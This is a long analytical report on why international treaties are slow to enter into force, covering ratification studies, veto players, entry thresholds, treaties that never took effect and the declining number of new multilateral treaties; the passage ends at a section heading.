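Most recent studies use event-history analysis, a method from medical statistics. Each observation records whether one state ratified one treaty in one year. A state drops out of the data once it ratifies, and a state that has not ratified when the data end is treated as censored.

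Elsig and Milewicz, in *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, followed 52 multilateral treaties from 1990 to 2008. Four of their cases show how the records work:

| State and treaty | Years in the data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, biodiversity convention | 1992–96 (4 yearly records) | Ratified in 1996 |
| Slovakia, biodiversity convention | 1993–94 (1 record, because Slovakia became a state in 1993) | Ratified in 1994 |
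| Ireland, corruption convention | 2003–08 (5 records) | Not ratified, so censored |
| Slovakia, corruption convention | 2003–06 (3 records) | Ratified in 2006 |

These cases contain 13 yearly records and three ratifications, a rate of 23 per cent a year. Leaving out Ireland's unfinished case would raise the rate to three in eight, or 38 per cent. (Ireland ratified the corruption convention in 2011.)

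Earlier researchers mostly counted how many treaties each country had ratified by a certain date. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of research on environmental treaties, explains why such counts mislead. One study of the Montreal Protocol stopped counting after three years, when most ratifications were still to come. Counts also depend on opportunity. Kiribati has few neighbours to make treaties with, so it will ratify fewer than Indonesia however willing it is.

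Event-history researchers often report hazard ratios from the Cox model, which Moser and Rose applied to trade talks. A ratio of 1.05 means that the rate of ratification is 5 per cent higher.

### Why signatures are a poor guide

In the three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the number of signatories to a UN convention against financing terrorism rose from 42 to 131. Many of the new signatories took a long time to ratify it.

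Elsig and Milewicz think diplomats explain part of this gap. Those who help to write a treaty become attached to the text and the bargain behind it, so they urge their governments to sign, but they have little influence over what parliaments do afterwards. The researchers counted the delegates each country sent to the talks for 13 prominent treaties. Each extra delegate made a country 1.5 to 5.3 per cent more likely to sign, depending on what else the model controlled for. Once the model controlled for features such as democracy and income, delegation size had no measurable effect on ratification.

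Delegation size may be linked to signature partly because governments that already favor a treaty have reason to send more people to negotiate it. But those governments should also ratify sooner, which would make the lack of an effect on ratification more surprising.

The countries that sign the most treaties are not the ones that ratify the most. Finland signed 42 of the 52 treaties, more than any other country, but was not among the ten that ratified the most. Romania, Slovenia, Latvia and Lithuania were among those ten, but none of them was among the top ten signatories. Bellelli and colleagues cite research suggesting that new European democracies ratified treaties to win recognition and to please the European Union, which many of them wanted to join.

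### Parliaments and other veto players

The best evidence on how parliaments affect ratification speed comes from treaties between two countries. Haftel and Thompson (2011) studied 2,595 investment treaties signed between 1959 and 2007 in *Delayed Ratification*. In these treaties, each country promises to protect the other's investors. The treaties have similar texts, so differences in speed come mainly from the countries. About half enter into force within two years of signature, but almost a quarter were not in force at the end of 2007, according to *The Politics of Investment Treaty Ratification*, a summary on the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency.

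Haftel and Thompson scored each country's legal requirements for ratification: 0 if the government can ratify without the legislature, 1 if it needs a majority in one chamber, 2 for a majority in two chambers, and 3 for a supermajority, such as two-thirds. They used the higher score in each pair, because an investment treaty enters into force only after both countries have ratified it. Their model predicted that nearly all treaties would be in force within five years if neither country needed legislative approval, but only about half if one country needed a majority in two chambers. Treaties one standard deviation above the average score entered into force at a rate more than 25 per cent lower than treaties with the average score.

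They also used a broader measure of veto players, the people or bodies whose agreement a government needs to change policy, such as coalition partners, courts and regional governments. An equally large difference on this measure lowered the rate by only about 8 per cent. Belgium has both kinds of obstacle, and its treaty with Colombia needed the approval of two federal chambers and three regional governments.

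Research on multilateral treaties gives mixed support for the idea that domestic constraints hinder ratification. One study in Bellelli and colleagues' survey, covering 220 environmental treaties and 162 countries, found that states whose constitutions require a supermajority were less likely to ratify. Another found that countries with more veto players were less likely to ratify the Kyoto Protocol. But Elsig and Milewicz found no significant effect from a general index of political constraints. The formal rules for approving treaties may matter more than how hard it is to change policy in general.

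A government that expected to lose the vote at home could avoid signing. American officials told Haftel and Thompson that a partner's failure to ratify usually surprised them. Countries that had reliably ratified past treaties also ratified new ones faster, perhaps because their partners could predict what would happen. Other governments sign with little hope of ratifying. Brazil signed 14 investment treaties in the 1990s, partly to shift the domestic debate in favour of foreign investment, and ratified none of them. The longest wait in the data was for a treaty between France and Chad, signed in 1960 and still not in force 47 years later.

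### The United States Senate

An American president can ratify a treaty under the Constitution's treaty clause only if two-thirds of the senators present consent. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it, so a treaty can fail with majority support. Haftel and Thompson cite the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which President Clinton signed in 1996. The treaty was generally popular, but Clinton could not find 67 votes for it. Senators can also use a treaty as leverage. Haftel and Thompson write that Republicans held up New START in 2010 as part of a wider political strategy rather than because of nuclear policy.

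Kelley and Pevehouse argue in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* that treaties stall not only because of opposition but also because the Senate's procedure takes up legislative time and political capital that presidents and senators would rather spend on something else. American economic agreements support this. Investment treaties have waited years for approval despite attracting hardly any opposition, while trade agreements, which are fiercely opposed, usually pass soon after Congress takes them up. Trade agreements need only a simple majority in each chamber and have usually had a deadline for the vote, whereas the Senate has no deadline for voting on a treaty.

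Trade agreements can still wait years for a vote in Congress. Congress did not pass the agreements with Panama, Colombia and South Korea, signed in 2006 and 2007, until 2011.

The United States ratified 34 of 76 treaties that were open to all states and concluded between 1990 and 2005, the second-lowest number in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Presidents can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, as Obama did with the Paris Agreement, but a later president can leave such an agreement just as easily. The drafters of a treaty that cannot enter into force without the United States have to allow for slow US ratification.

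### Democracies and human rights treaties

Democracies generally ratify faster, even though they tend to have more veto players. Elsig and Milewicz found that each extra point on a democracy scale from −10 to +10 raised the rate of ratification by 3 to 4 per cent, so a full democracy ratified at about twice the rate of a full autocracy. Bellelli and colleagues report that studies of environmental treaties also consistently find a positive link. The effect was small for investment treaties, at about 5 per cent for a one-standard-deviation increase in democracy.

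Elections affect when countries ratify treaties. One study of 41 global environmental treaties found that developing countries tended to ratify shortly before elections and rich countries shortly after.

Human rights treaties mainly set out a government's duties to its own citizens. Other governments rarely enforce them, so the pressure to comply comes mainly from courts, legislatures and campaigners at home. *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?* (Hathaway, 2007) examined how more than 160 countries ratified three of these treaties, on torture, civil and political rights, and discrimination against women, over several decades. Hathaway argues that a democracy with a poor human rights record has a reason to hold back, because its own courts may make it comply, while an autocracy with an equally poor record can ratify with little risk.

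If Hathaway is right, democracies that already comply with a treaty ratify it easily, while those that would have to change hesitate, and the average effect of democracy obscures this difference. For forecasting, whether a treaty would force a government to change matters more than whether that government is democratic.

*Sovereignty Relinquished*, a study of the UN's two main human rights covenants, provides some evidence that governments hesitate over enforcement. States that ratify the covenant on civil and political rights can also join a protocol that lets individuals complain to a UN committee. By 2000, 67 per cent of the covenant's members had joined the protocol, on average about four years after joining the covenant.

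### Cost, money and neighbours

Stricter obligations also slow the ratification of environmental treaties. A study of 200 agreements, which Bellelli and colleagues describe as the largest of its kind, found that stricter obligations reduced participation but stronger monitoring and enforcement did not. When treaties offered poorer countries money or technical help, more of them joined. Even so, high-income countries had ratified 57 per cent of the environmental treaties open to them, compared with 36 per cent for the least developed countries.

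A government is also more likely to ratify once others have. In earlier work on 258 environmental agreements, Bellelli, Scarpa and Aftab estimated that a country's probability of ratifying rises by as much as 80 per cent if all its neighbours ratify. The effect was smaller for the Montreal Protocol, where governments' influence on one another shortened the time to ratification by an average of 12 per cent, or 208 days. Trade was the most important link, probably because the protocol restricted trade with non-members. Neighbours had no significant influence on ratification of the Kyoto Protocol.

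When neighbouring governments ratify a treaty around the same time, it is hard to tell whether they are imitating each other or responding to a shared cause. They often have the same interests and attend the same summits, and members of the European Union sometimes ratify together. Researchers try to separate the two explanations by testing whether earlier ratifications predict later ones, but shared interest in a subject within a region will produce that pattern even if no government copies another.

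Interest in a treaty also fades. Bellelli and colleagues conclude that the first year is crucial, because treaties attract fewer ratifications as time passes. Part of this decline must occur because eager states ratify early, leaving the reluctant ones.

### From national delays to entry lag

The ratification threshold determines how these national delays add up to an entry lag. Suppose that n states could ratify a treaty, that each has the same yearly rate r, and that they decide independently. The expected time until the kth ratification is:

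T = (1/r) × [1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)]

Each fraction, divided by r, is the average wait for one more ratification. If there are 190 states and r is 10 per cent a year, ratifications start at a rate of 19 a year, so the first takes an average of 1/19 of a year, or about 19 days. After 29 ratifications, 161 states remain and the rate has fallen to 16.1 a year. The average waits for the first 30 ratifications add up to 1.7 years.

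If the treaty needs ratification by particular states, only those states count, so n and k both equal the number of states on the list. For three named states, the sum is 10 × (1/3 + 1/2 + 1), or 18.3 years. The wait for the last state makes up ten of those years, because no other state can ratify in its place.

The 10 per cent rate is an assumption, but Elsig and Milewicz's data provide a check. Their full set of treaties had 4,439 ratifications in 78,187 yearly records, or 5.7 per cent a year. The rate for the 13 prominent treaties was about 14 per cent.

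| Requirement | Expected wait at 5.7 per cent | At 10 per cent | At 14 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 30 of 190 states | 3.0 years | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |
| Any 60 of 190 states | 6.6 years | 3.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 3 named states | 32 years | 18 years | 13 years |
| 44 named states | 77 years | 44 years | 31 years |

These figures leave out the waiting period that most treaties add after the last required ratification. If a regional organisation such as the European Union ratifies alongside its members, its ratification does not count towards the number required, according to *Article 36*, a commentary on the UN Watercourses Convention, which covers shared rivers.

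### Why independence matters

States do not decide independently, and a forecast that assumes they do will be far too precise. If each of 190 states independently had a 10 per cent chance of ratifying each year, the 60th ratification would nearly always come between 2.8 and 4.8 years after a treaty opened. The High Seas Treaty reached 60 ratifications in two years. The Law of the Sea Convention took almost 11, partly because the dispute over seabed mining held back many industrial countries at once.

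When a treaty requires ratification by named states, the formula can overestimate or underestimate the wait. The Partial Test Ban Treaty named three countries, but they had written it, and all three ratified within 66 days of signing. If two rivals each refuse to ratify first, however, the wait has no limit. This risk grows with the number of named states, as the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which names 44, suggests.

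The formula also uses the same ratification rate for every state. If half of the 190 states instead ratify at 20 per cent a year and the other half never do, the average is still 10 per cent, but the 60th ratification takes 4.9 years instead of 3.8, and a threshold of 100 can never be met. A single country that never ratifies makes little difference if a treaty needs only a set number of ratifications, but it prevents entry into force if the treaty requires that country's ratification.

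### Comparing the formula with real treaties

KEI (Knowledge Ecology International, a non-profit group that works on intellectual property) compiled the thresholds and entry lags of 50 agreements.

| Type of agreement | Number | Median threshold | Median entry lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 9 | 6 | 3.0 years |
| Patents, trademarks and other industrial property | 20 | 5 | 4.0 years |
| Other subjects | 21 | 20 | 1.9 years |

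The last group is the quickest, but it would be the slowest if thresholds were the main cause of delay. The formula gives three months for five ratifications out of 190 and 1.1 years for 20.

KEI mistakenly dates the Mine Ban Convention's entry into force to 2009 instead of 1999. Correcting this lowers the mean lag for other subjects from 3.4 to 2.9 years and the median from 1.9 to 1.8, which makes the contrast slightly stronger. KEI's averages also exclude treaties that were not yet in force. One of them, a 2012 treaty on performers' rights in films, needed 30 ratifications and entered into force only in 2020.

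A more likely explanation for the contrast is that few countries wanted the industrial property treaties. Several deal with matters such as trademark classification, and many date from the 1950s to the 1970s, when the world had fewer states. If only 15 countries are interested and each ratifies at 10 per cent a year, the fifth ratification takes 3.9 years, close to the actual median. So the n in the formula should be the number of countries that might join. Drafters probably also choose low thresholds because they expect few members, which would make a low threshold a sign of weak interest.

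Treaties with the same threshold also differ widely from one another:

| Threshold | Formula (190 states, 10 per cent) | Actual entry lags in KEI's data |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 years | Rights of the child, 0.8; rights of persons with disabilities, 1.4; underwater cultural heritage, 7.2 |
| 30 | 1.7 years | Biodiversity, 1.6; the 1996 copyright treaty, 5.2 |
| 35 | 2.0 years | Economic, social and cultural rights, 9.1; Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, 10.7 |
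| 50 | 3.0 years | UN climate convention, 1.9; Stockholm Convention, 3.0 |

The two treaties with a threshold of 35 date from the 1960s, when the UN had about 120 members, but adjusting for that raises the formula's estimate to only about three and a half years. The UN Watercourses Convention also needed 35 ratifications and took 17 years, from 1997 to 2014. The formula is therefore useful for comparing a simple count of ratifications with a list of named states that must ratify, and for estimating the effect of changing the threshold alone. It cannot predict how long a treaty will take to enter into force without an estimate of how many governments want it and how strongly.

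### The cost of a low threshold

A low threshold brings a treaty into force early, but at first the treaty binds few countries. In the example above, a treaty with a threshold of 30 takes effect after 1.7 years and binds 30 of 190 states. With a threshold of 60, it takes effect two years later with twice as many members. If states decided independently, a low threshold would have no long-run disadvantage, because about 120 states would have joined after ten years in either case. The disadvantage comes from states that will not accept a duty unless their competitors do too.

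That concern varies with the subject. Diallo (2014), in *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds*, a student paper at Temple University, coded 74 multilateral treaties by whether they required ratification by particular states or groups of states. Only one of the 21 human rights treaties did. One country can hold fair trials whether or not its neighbours do, but a country that cuts its emissions or gives up a weapon can lose out if others do not follow.

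Diallo also cites research showing that officials look at a treaty's threshold when deciding whether joining is worthwhile. A threshold set too low can make a treaty look ineffective, and one set too high may keep it from ever taking effect. Bellelli and colleagues discuss a study of 55 environmental agreements in which treaties with a participation threshold attracted more ratifications, perhaps because governments knew they would not be bound alone. Early entry into force can also attract members, since countries that want a vote at the first meeting of the parties have to join in time.

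Entry-into-force conditions based on shares, like those of the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, are a compromise that works only if enough countries can substitute for one another. If two countries hold most of a technology, any share large enough to be useful requires both to ratify, so the condition has the same effect as naming them.

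## How many treaties never enter into force?

About one in ten of the older treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General has never entered into force. Counts of all treaties at a single date give higher figures, from about a fifth to nearly two-fifths, because they include recent treaties still collecting ratifications. None of these figures includes negotiations that ended without a treaty.

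### Three counts

| Collection | Date | Treaties | Not in force | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General | June 1968 | 179 | 41 | 23 per cent |
| Inter-American treaties deposited with the Organization of American States | July 1984 | 53 | 10 | 19 per cent |
| Treaties of the African Union and its predecessor | July 2025 | 65 | 25 | 38 per cent |

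The two older counts appear in *Limited acceptance of international treaties*, an entry in the online encyclopedia of world problems published by the Union of International Associations (UIA). UIA does not cite a document for either. The 1968 figure probably comes from UNITAR, the UN's training and research institute, which was studying the subject at the time. UNITAR's *Acceptance of Human Rights Treaties* (1968) contains the same complaint in similar words, that states adopt treaties almost unanimously but only a minority then accept them. *Toward wider acceptance of UN treaties* (Schachter, Nawaz and Fried, 1971) reports the institute's broader research. For the 1984 figure, the only source UIA mentions is the depositary.

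The African figure is more reliable because it comes from the African Union's own *Progress Report of the Ministerial Committee on the Challenges of Ratification* (2025).

### Why a count at one date overstates failure

A depositary that regularly receives new treaties will always have some waiting for ratifications. Suppose governments adopted the 179 treaties at a steady pace between 1946 and 1968, about eight a year, and each took four years to enter into force. Then 32 treaties (8 × 4) would be waiting at any moment, even if all of them eventually entered into force. Ordinary delay could therefore explain most of the 41.

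UNITAR's paper lists 16 human rights treaties that the UN had adopted by early 1968. Five of them were not yet in force, but all five have entered into force since. The convention against racial discrimination did so in January 1969, the 1961 convention on reducing statelessness in December 1975, and the two human rights covenants and a protocol in 1976. The statelessness convention had looked unlikely to enter into force, with only five signatures and one ratification after more than six years.

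A more recent list covers a wider range of subjects. The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaty Framework* (2011), a booklet that encouraged governments to join more treaties, marks 15 of the instruments it promoted as not yet in force. Ten have since entered into force.

| Instrument | Adopted | Entered into force |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment banning exports of hazardous waste to poorer countries | 1995 | 2019 |
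| Amendment on meetings of the UN women's rights committee | 1995 | No |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996 | No |
| UN Watercourses Convention | 1997 | 2014 |
| Protocol on liability for hazardous waste | 1999 | No |
| Amendment giving Belarus a target under the Kyoto Protocol | 2006 | No |
| Protocol on complaints about economic and social rights | 2008 | 2013 |
| Convention on contracts for carrying goods by sea | 2008 | No |
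| Central African small arms convention | 2010 | 2017 |
| International Criminal Court amendment on certain weapons | 2010 | 2012 |
| International Criminal Court amendments on aggression | 2010 | 2013 |
| International Cocoa Agreement | 2010 | 2012 |
| Agreement on a think tank for landlocked countries | 2010 | 2017 |
| Protocol on liability for genetically modified organisms | 2010 | 2018 |
| Protocol on access to genetic resources | 2010 | 2014 |

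Eight of the nine instruments adopted between 2008 and 2010 have entered into force, compared with only two of the six older ones. The UN chose instruments it wanted to promote, so the list is not a random sample, and the two amendments to the criminal court's statute could enter into force easily because each takes effect for a state one year after that state ratifies. But the pattern fits Bellelli and colleagues' finding that interest in a treaty fades with time.

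Treaties sometimes enter into force after decades of delay. The amendment on hazardous waste took 24 years, partly because members disagreed until 2011 about whether its three-quarters threshold referred to the 1995 membership or the larger membership later on. The African Union's *OAU/AU Treaties, Conventions, Protocols & Charters* list shows that a 1967 convention on plant diseases entered into force in October 1992, 25 years after its adoption.

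### The UN's treaties in 2026

The United Nations' online collection has 704 entries, but this is a poor base for calculating the percentage of treaties that never enter into force, because it lists amendments separately and includes dozens of old agreements on coffee, sugar and cocoa that governments replaced every few years. The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General* (2026), a printed list, marks terminated treaties with an asterisk but has no mark for treaties not in force.

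Ten chapters of the printed list cover diplomatic relations, human rights, refugees, the status of women, crime, the law of the sea, the law of treaties, outer space, disarmament and the environment. Of the 94 treaties in these chapters, seven are not in force. This count leaves out terminated treaties and the protocols and amendments that the list places under a parent treaty.

| Age in April 2026 | Treaties | Not in force |
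|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 years | 4 | 1 |
| 10 to 20 years | 6 | 0 |
| More than 20 years | 84 | 6 |

The recent one is the UN cybercrime convention, adopted in December 2024. The six old ones make up 7 per cent of their age group:

- a 1975 convention on states' missions to international organisations
- a 1983 convention on dividing state property and debts when a country breaks up
- the 1986 companion to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties
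- the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996
- a 2003 protocol on liability for industrial accidents that pollute shared rivers
- a 2004 convention on when states are immune from foreign courts

Treaties on commerce are less often in force. In the chapter on trade and development, at least four of the 17 treaties more than 20 years old are not in force. These four deal with international bills of exchange, liability at transport terminals, a development bank for the Middle East, and the sale of unpaid invoices. The count of 17 excludes GATT, which governments applied only provisionally. Adding this chapter raises the share of older treaties not in force to about one in ten. Including the long chapter on transport would probably raise it further, because that chapter has several unsuccessful conventions on liability.

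This is not quite a rate of permanent failure, because a treaty counted here can still enter into force. The 1975 convention has 34 of the 35 ratifications it needs, though its entry into force would change little because most of the countries that host large international organisations have not joined. The count can also miss failures, because the UN marks some abandoned treaties, such as the 1948 charter of the International Trade Organization, as terminated.

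### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty left out. The General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996. By April 2026, according to the United Nations, 178 states had consented to be bound by it, six more than belong to the Law of the Sea Convention. It is still not in force, because its text names 44 states that must all ratify, and nine of them have not done so or have changed their minds:

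- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.
- Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying that it wanted to match the American position.

The 44 are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia wanted a list that included India, Pakistan and Israel, which had nuclear programmes outside the NPT. India objected to being on the list and blocked the text in the Conference on Disarmament in August 1996, so Australia took it to the General Assembly, which could adopt it by a vote without consensus. The arms trade campaigners got around a consensus rule in the same way 17 years later. But the Assembly could only adopt the text, not remove India from the list, and every state on the list can block entry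 into force.

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Since then governments have met every two years to discuss how to speed up ratification, but the treaty does not let them lower the threshold for entry into force. The treaty had 178 ratifications in May 2025, according to the United Nations, and the same number a year later.

If the test ban had needed only 65 ratifications, from any states, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, it would have entered into force more than 20 years ago, but without binding the United States, China, India or Pakistan. The drafters rejected that outcome because some nuclear powers did not want to give up testing while others remained free to test. By the calculation in the previous section, 44 named states would be expected to take decades to ratify even if all were willing, so requiring all of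 them was a large risk from the start.

Governments have nonetheless put much of the treaty into practice. The signatories set up a preparatory organisation in Vienna, which runs a network of more than 300 stations that monitor the ground, sea and air for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017. The organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force.

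Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has ratified a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose before it enters into force, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed". UIA points out that a long delay frees the state from this duty. No rule defines how long is too long, but a government could reasonably argue that 30 years is. States that have signed but not ratified have the same duty, without this time limit.

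### Thresholds that count ships or cargo

A threshold that depends on a share of an industry can keep a treaty out of force even when many governments have joined. In 1977 a conference in Torremolinos, Spain, adopted a convention on the safety of fishing vessels. It needed 15 states that together had at least half of the world's larger fishing vessels, and it never entered into force. Governments replaced it in 1993 with a protocol that required 15 states with 14,000 vessels between them, which also never entered into force. A third version, agreed in Cape Town in 2012, required 22 states but only 3,600 vessels, and it was still not in force ten years later.

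The fishing treaties also show how replacing one treaty with another affects a count. Once governments had agreed on the 1993 protocol, they had no reason to ratify the 1977 convention, and the Cape Town agreement then removed the reason to ratify the protocol. Counting each text separately would give at least two permanent failures, although there has been only one long attempt to set safety rules for fishing boats. Such replacements are common enough to inflate the share of treaties that appear to fail. The delay is still real, since the attempt had lasted 45 years by 2022.

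An industry threshold is not always the main obstacle to entry into force. A 1986 UN convention on ship registration requires 40 states with a quarter of the world's tonnage, but it has only about 15 parties, so it would not be in force even without the tonnage condition. The convention was meant to ensure a real connection between a ship and the country whose flag it flies, and several of the largest registries earn their income from ships that have no such connection.

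The 2010 cocoa agreement included a way around this problem. To enter into force, it needed at least five exporting countries with 80 per cent of exports, and importing countries with 60 per cent of imports. If these conditions were not met by September 2011, the head of UNCTAD was to call a meeting of the governments that had joined, and they could put the agreement into force among themselves. It took effect in October 2012. Such a clause suits a subject like cocoa, where an agreement is still useful with partial membership. The test ban's drafters would not have wanted one, for the same reason that they listed 44 states.

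### Lost interest and lack of staff

Some treaties never enter into force because they lose their purpose before enough countries ratify them. In November 2006 the members of the Kyoto Protocol agreed to add Belarus to the countries with emission targets for 2008 to 2012. The amendment needed ratification by three-quarters of the members, most of which had nothing to gain from it, and too few ratified it before the period ended.

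Other treaties never interested many governments. The 1983 convention on state property and debts applies only when a country breaks up, and few governments expect theirs to. It needs 15 parties to enter into force and has about half that number. After Yugoslavia broke up, its successor states negotiated their own agreement, which they signed in Vienna in June 2001.

Governments can also fail to join treaties they support. UNITAR's researchers asked delegates to the UN in 1967 why ratification was so slow, and many from Asia, Africa and Latin America mentioned a shortage of lawyers and administrators. Somebody has to study the treaty, compare it with national law, draft any new legislation and often translate the text. The legal adviser of one African government, which had accepted about 25 per cent of UN treaties, said he would have recommended accepting 80 per cent if he had had enough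 time and staff. States with small populations had taken up 11 per cent of their opportunities to join human rights treaties, compared with 21 per cent for all states.

An adviser's estimate of what he would have recommended is weak evidence of what his government would have done. Still, the African Union's 2025 report gives much the same reasons nearly 60 years later: a lack of translations and technical capacity, limited consultation, and outdated treaties. UIA describes developing countries that sent a single delegate to an environmental negotiation, who then had to take the treaty through several ministries, the cabinet and parliament. These obstacles delay treaties that need a set number of ratifications more than treaties that need ratification by named large states, which have plenty of lawyers.

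UIA suggests that a treaty that never enters into force may still influence government policy, national legislation and later bilateral treaties. Courts have cited parts of the 2004 convention on state immunity, for example, as evidence of customary law. Such effects depend on governments continuing to agree with the text. The United States, for instance, eventually stopped observing SALT II.

### Talks that never produced a treaty

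The Multilateral Agreement on Investment does not appear in any depositary's list. Ministers of the OECD countries launched talks on it in May 1995. It would have opened their economies to one another's investors, protected those investors from unfair treatment, and let them take governments to arbitration. Negotiators missed deadlines in May 1997 and April 1998.

By then they had a long draft full of disputed passages. France and Canada wanted to exempt films and other cultural industries. The European Union objected to American laws that punished foreign companies for doing business in Cuba. Campaigners had obtained and published a draft in 1997, and argued that the agreement would let companies challenge environmental and labour laws. France left the talks in October 1998, and the OECD ended them that December, three years and seven months after the launch.

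The failure hurt governments less than it might have because they already had a large and growing network of two-country investment treaties, and they kept signing more. When a substitute is available, every party has a reason to hold out for better terms, which may be why rich countries that agreed on most of the principles could not agree on a text.

The effort to agree on a fissile material treaty has gone on much longer and made less progress. The treaty would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. President Clinton proposed it in September 1993, and the General Assembly endorsed it without a vote that December. In March 1995 the Conference on Disarmament agreed on a negotiating mandate, which did not settle whether the treaty would cover existing stocks as well as future production but allowed states to raise the matter during the talks.

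The talks have hardly taken place. The Conference set up a negotiating committee in August 1998, but it met for only a few weeks. The Conference has to agree on its programme each year, and it did not renew the committee. In May 2009 it adopted a programme that included the treaty, but Pakistan then prevented the work from starting. Pakistan's main objection is that a ban on future production alone would make India's lead in stocks permanent. Several other governments would refuse a treaty that covered stocks, so the question of whether to include them, left open in 1995, became the obstacle.

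The United States, Russia, Britain and France have said they no longer produce fissile material for weapons. This makes the treaty less urgent for them, but it does not restrain the countries that still produce it.

A researcher would have to record these two cases differently. The investment agreement failed on a known date. More than 31 years after its mandate, the fissile material treaty, like the Doha round, could be recorded as censored (still pending) or as a failure that no government has declared.

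Calculating a failure rate for all proposed treaties would require the kind of dataset that Guest looked for in 2023 and did not find. The closest substitutes, from Konken and Lee and from Baccini, cover only economic agreements. A general dataset would also need a rule for what counts as a proposal. If campaigners' drafts counted, nearly all proposals would fail. If only proposals with a formal negotiating mandate counted, the failure rate would be much lower, and the plastics talks, the Doha round and the fissile material treaty would still be undecided.

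The partial data suggest that more attempts end before signature than after it. Konken and Lee found that a third to a half of negotiations failed, while one in ten older UN treaties that reached an agreed text never entered into force. The comparison is rough, because economic deals involving two North American countries differ from treaties open to the whole world, and some of those UN treaties needed only a few states to enter into force.

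## Are states making fewer treaties?

Yes. In the 2000s governments deposited about 20 new multilateral treaties with the UN Secretary-General, compared with 34 to 37 in each of the five decades before. The rate has probably fallen further since.

### The number of new treaties

*When Structures Become Shackles* (Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters, 2014) counts the entries in the UN's online treaty collection by decade. Its first series covers only new treaties, and its second covers every entry, including protocols, amendments and annexes to older treaties.

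| Decade | New treaties | All entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 36 | Not given |
| 1960s | 35 | 57 |
| 1970s | 36 | 102 |
| 1980s | 34 | 99 |
| 1990s | 37 | 109 |
| 2000s | 20 | 77 |

These are totals for ten years, but later writers have misread them as yearly figures. Kravik, citing Pauwelyn and colleagues, writes that the number of new treaties was below two a year after 2000 and had never been below 34 "in any year" in the five decades before. At 34 a year, those decades would have produced 1,700 treaties, but the whole collection had only 507 when Pauwelyn and colleagues wrote. The correct comparison is between about three and a half treaties a year before 2000 and two a year after.

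The newspaper column *Why global law-making has stalled, and what still works* (Ampong, 2025) repeats the mistake. It contrasts more than 30 new agreements a year in the twentieth century with barely two now, and cites the UN Treaty Series. That series is a larger collection that includes regional treaties. It has about 41 multilateral treaties a year from the 1990s, but still 26 a year from the 2000s.

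Pauwelyn and colleagues made a smaller mistake. They report no new treaties for 2011 to 2013, although elsewhere in the article they mention the Arms Trade Treaty of April 2013. Governments also adopted the Minamata Convention and an agreement on inland ports in Asia that year.

The first 18 chapters of the United Nations' April 2026 list, which cover subjects such as human rights, trade, transport and crime, allow a partial update. Excluding protocols and amendments, they contain 18 treaties from the 1990s, 18 from the 2000s, four from the 2010s and four from 2020 onwards. The drop in these chapters came around 2010, a decade later than in Pauwelyn and colleagues' series. Their figure of 20 for the 2000s is probably a little low, because the list's later chapters add the Stockholm Convention, the cluster munitions convention and several commodity agreements to the 18 from that decade.

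The ten chapters counted in the previous section follow a similar pattern, with about 14 treaties a decade up to April 2006, six from the next ten years and four from the ten years after that.

National records also show a decline, but its size varies widely. The American figures in the table come from Buys's *An Empirical Look at U.S. Treaty Practice* (2014), and the others from Pauwelyn and colleagues.

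| Record | 1990s | 2000s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Treaty Series, multilateral | 406 | 262 | −35 per cent |
| UN Treaty Series, two-party | 12,566 | 9,484 | −25 per cent |
| Multilateral treaties the United States joined | 105 | 62 | −41 per cent |
| France, multilateral (excluding European treaties) | 206 | 90 | −56 per cent |
| Netherlands, multilateral | 619 | 587 | −5 per cent |

The Treaty Series figures overstate the fall. Governments register a treaty there only after it enters into force, so Pauwelyn and colleagues' count missed treaties from the 2000s that were still collecting ratifications, another case of censoring. The 1990s were also a high starting point for the United States, whose 105 treaties were a record.

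*The End of Treaties?* (Opinio Juris, 2014) objects to talk of decline because more treaties were in force than ever before, with over 64,000 registered at the UN. That is true but compatible with the counts above, because the number of treaties in force grows as long as governments make new ones faster than old ones end.

### What the counts leave out

A count of new treaties omits some of the most important agreements in this report. It leaves out the Montreal and Kyoto protocols and the Paris Agreement because the UN lists them under older conventions. It also misses regional treaties that governments don't deposit with the UN, and rules that change without a new treaty, such as the adjustments that speed up cuts under the Montreal Protocol. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, updates much of its safety convention by "tacit acceptance", which lets changes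 take effect without each member having to ratify them.

Treaty bodies also produce a lot of guidance. Members of the tobacco convention had adopted seven sets of non-binding guidelines by 2014, and members of the Montreal Protocol had taken hundreds of decisions. *The Many Paths of Change in International Law* argues more generally that international law changes by different routes in different fields, so a study of only one route will miss much of the change.

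This objection is only partly right. Protocols, amendments and similar entries fell from 72 in the 1990s to 57 in the 2000s (the second series minus the first). If governments had moved to them from new treaties, the number would have risen. Regional treaties cannot make up the difference either, because the Treaty Series count includes them and also fell. Decisions by treaty bodies may well have increased, but nobody has counted them over time.

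### Four explanations

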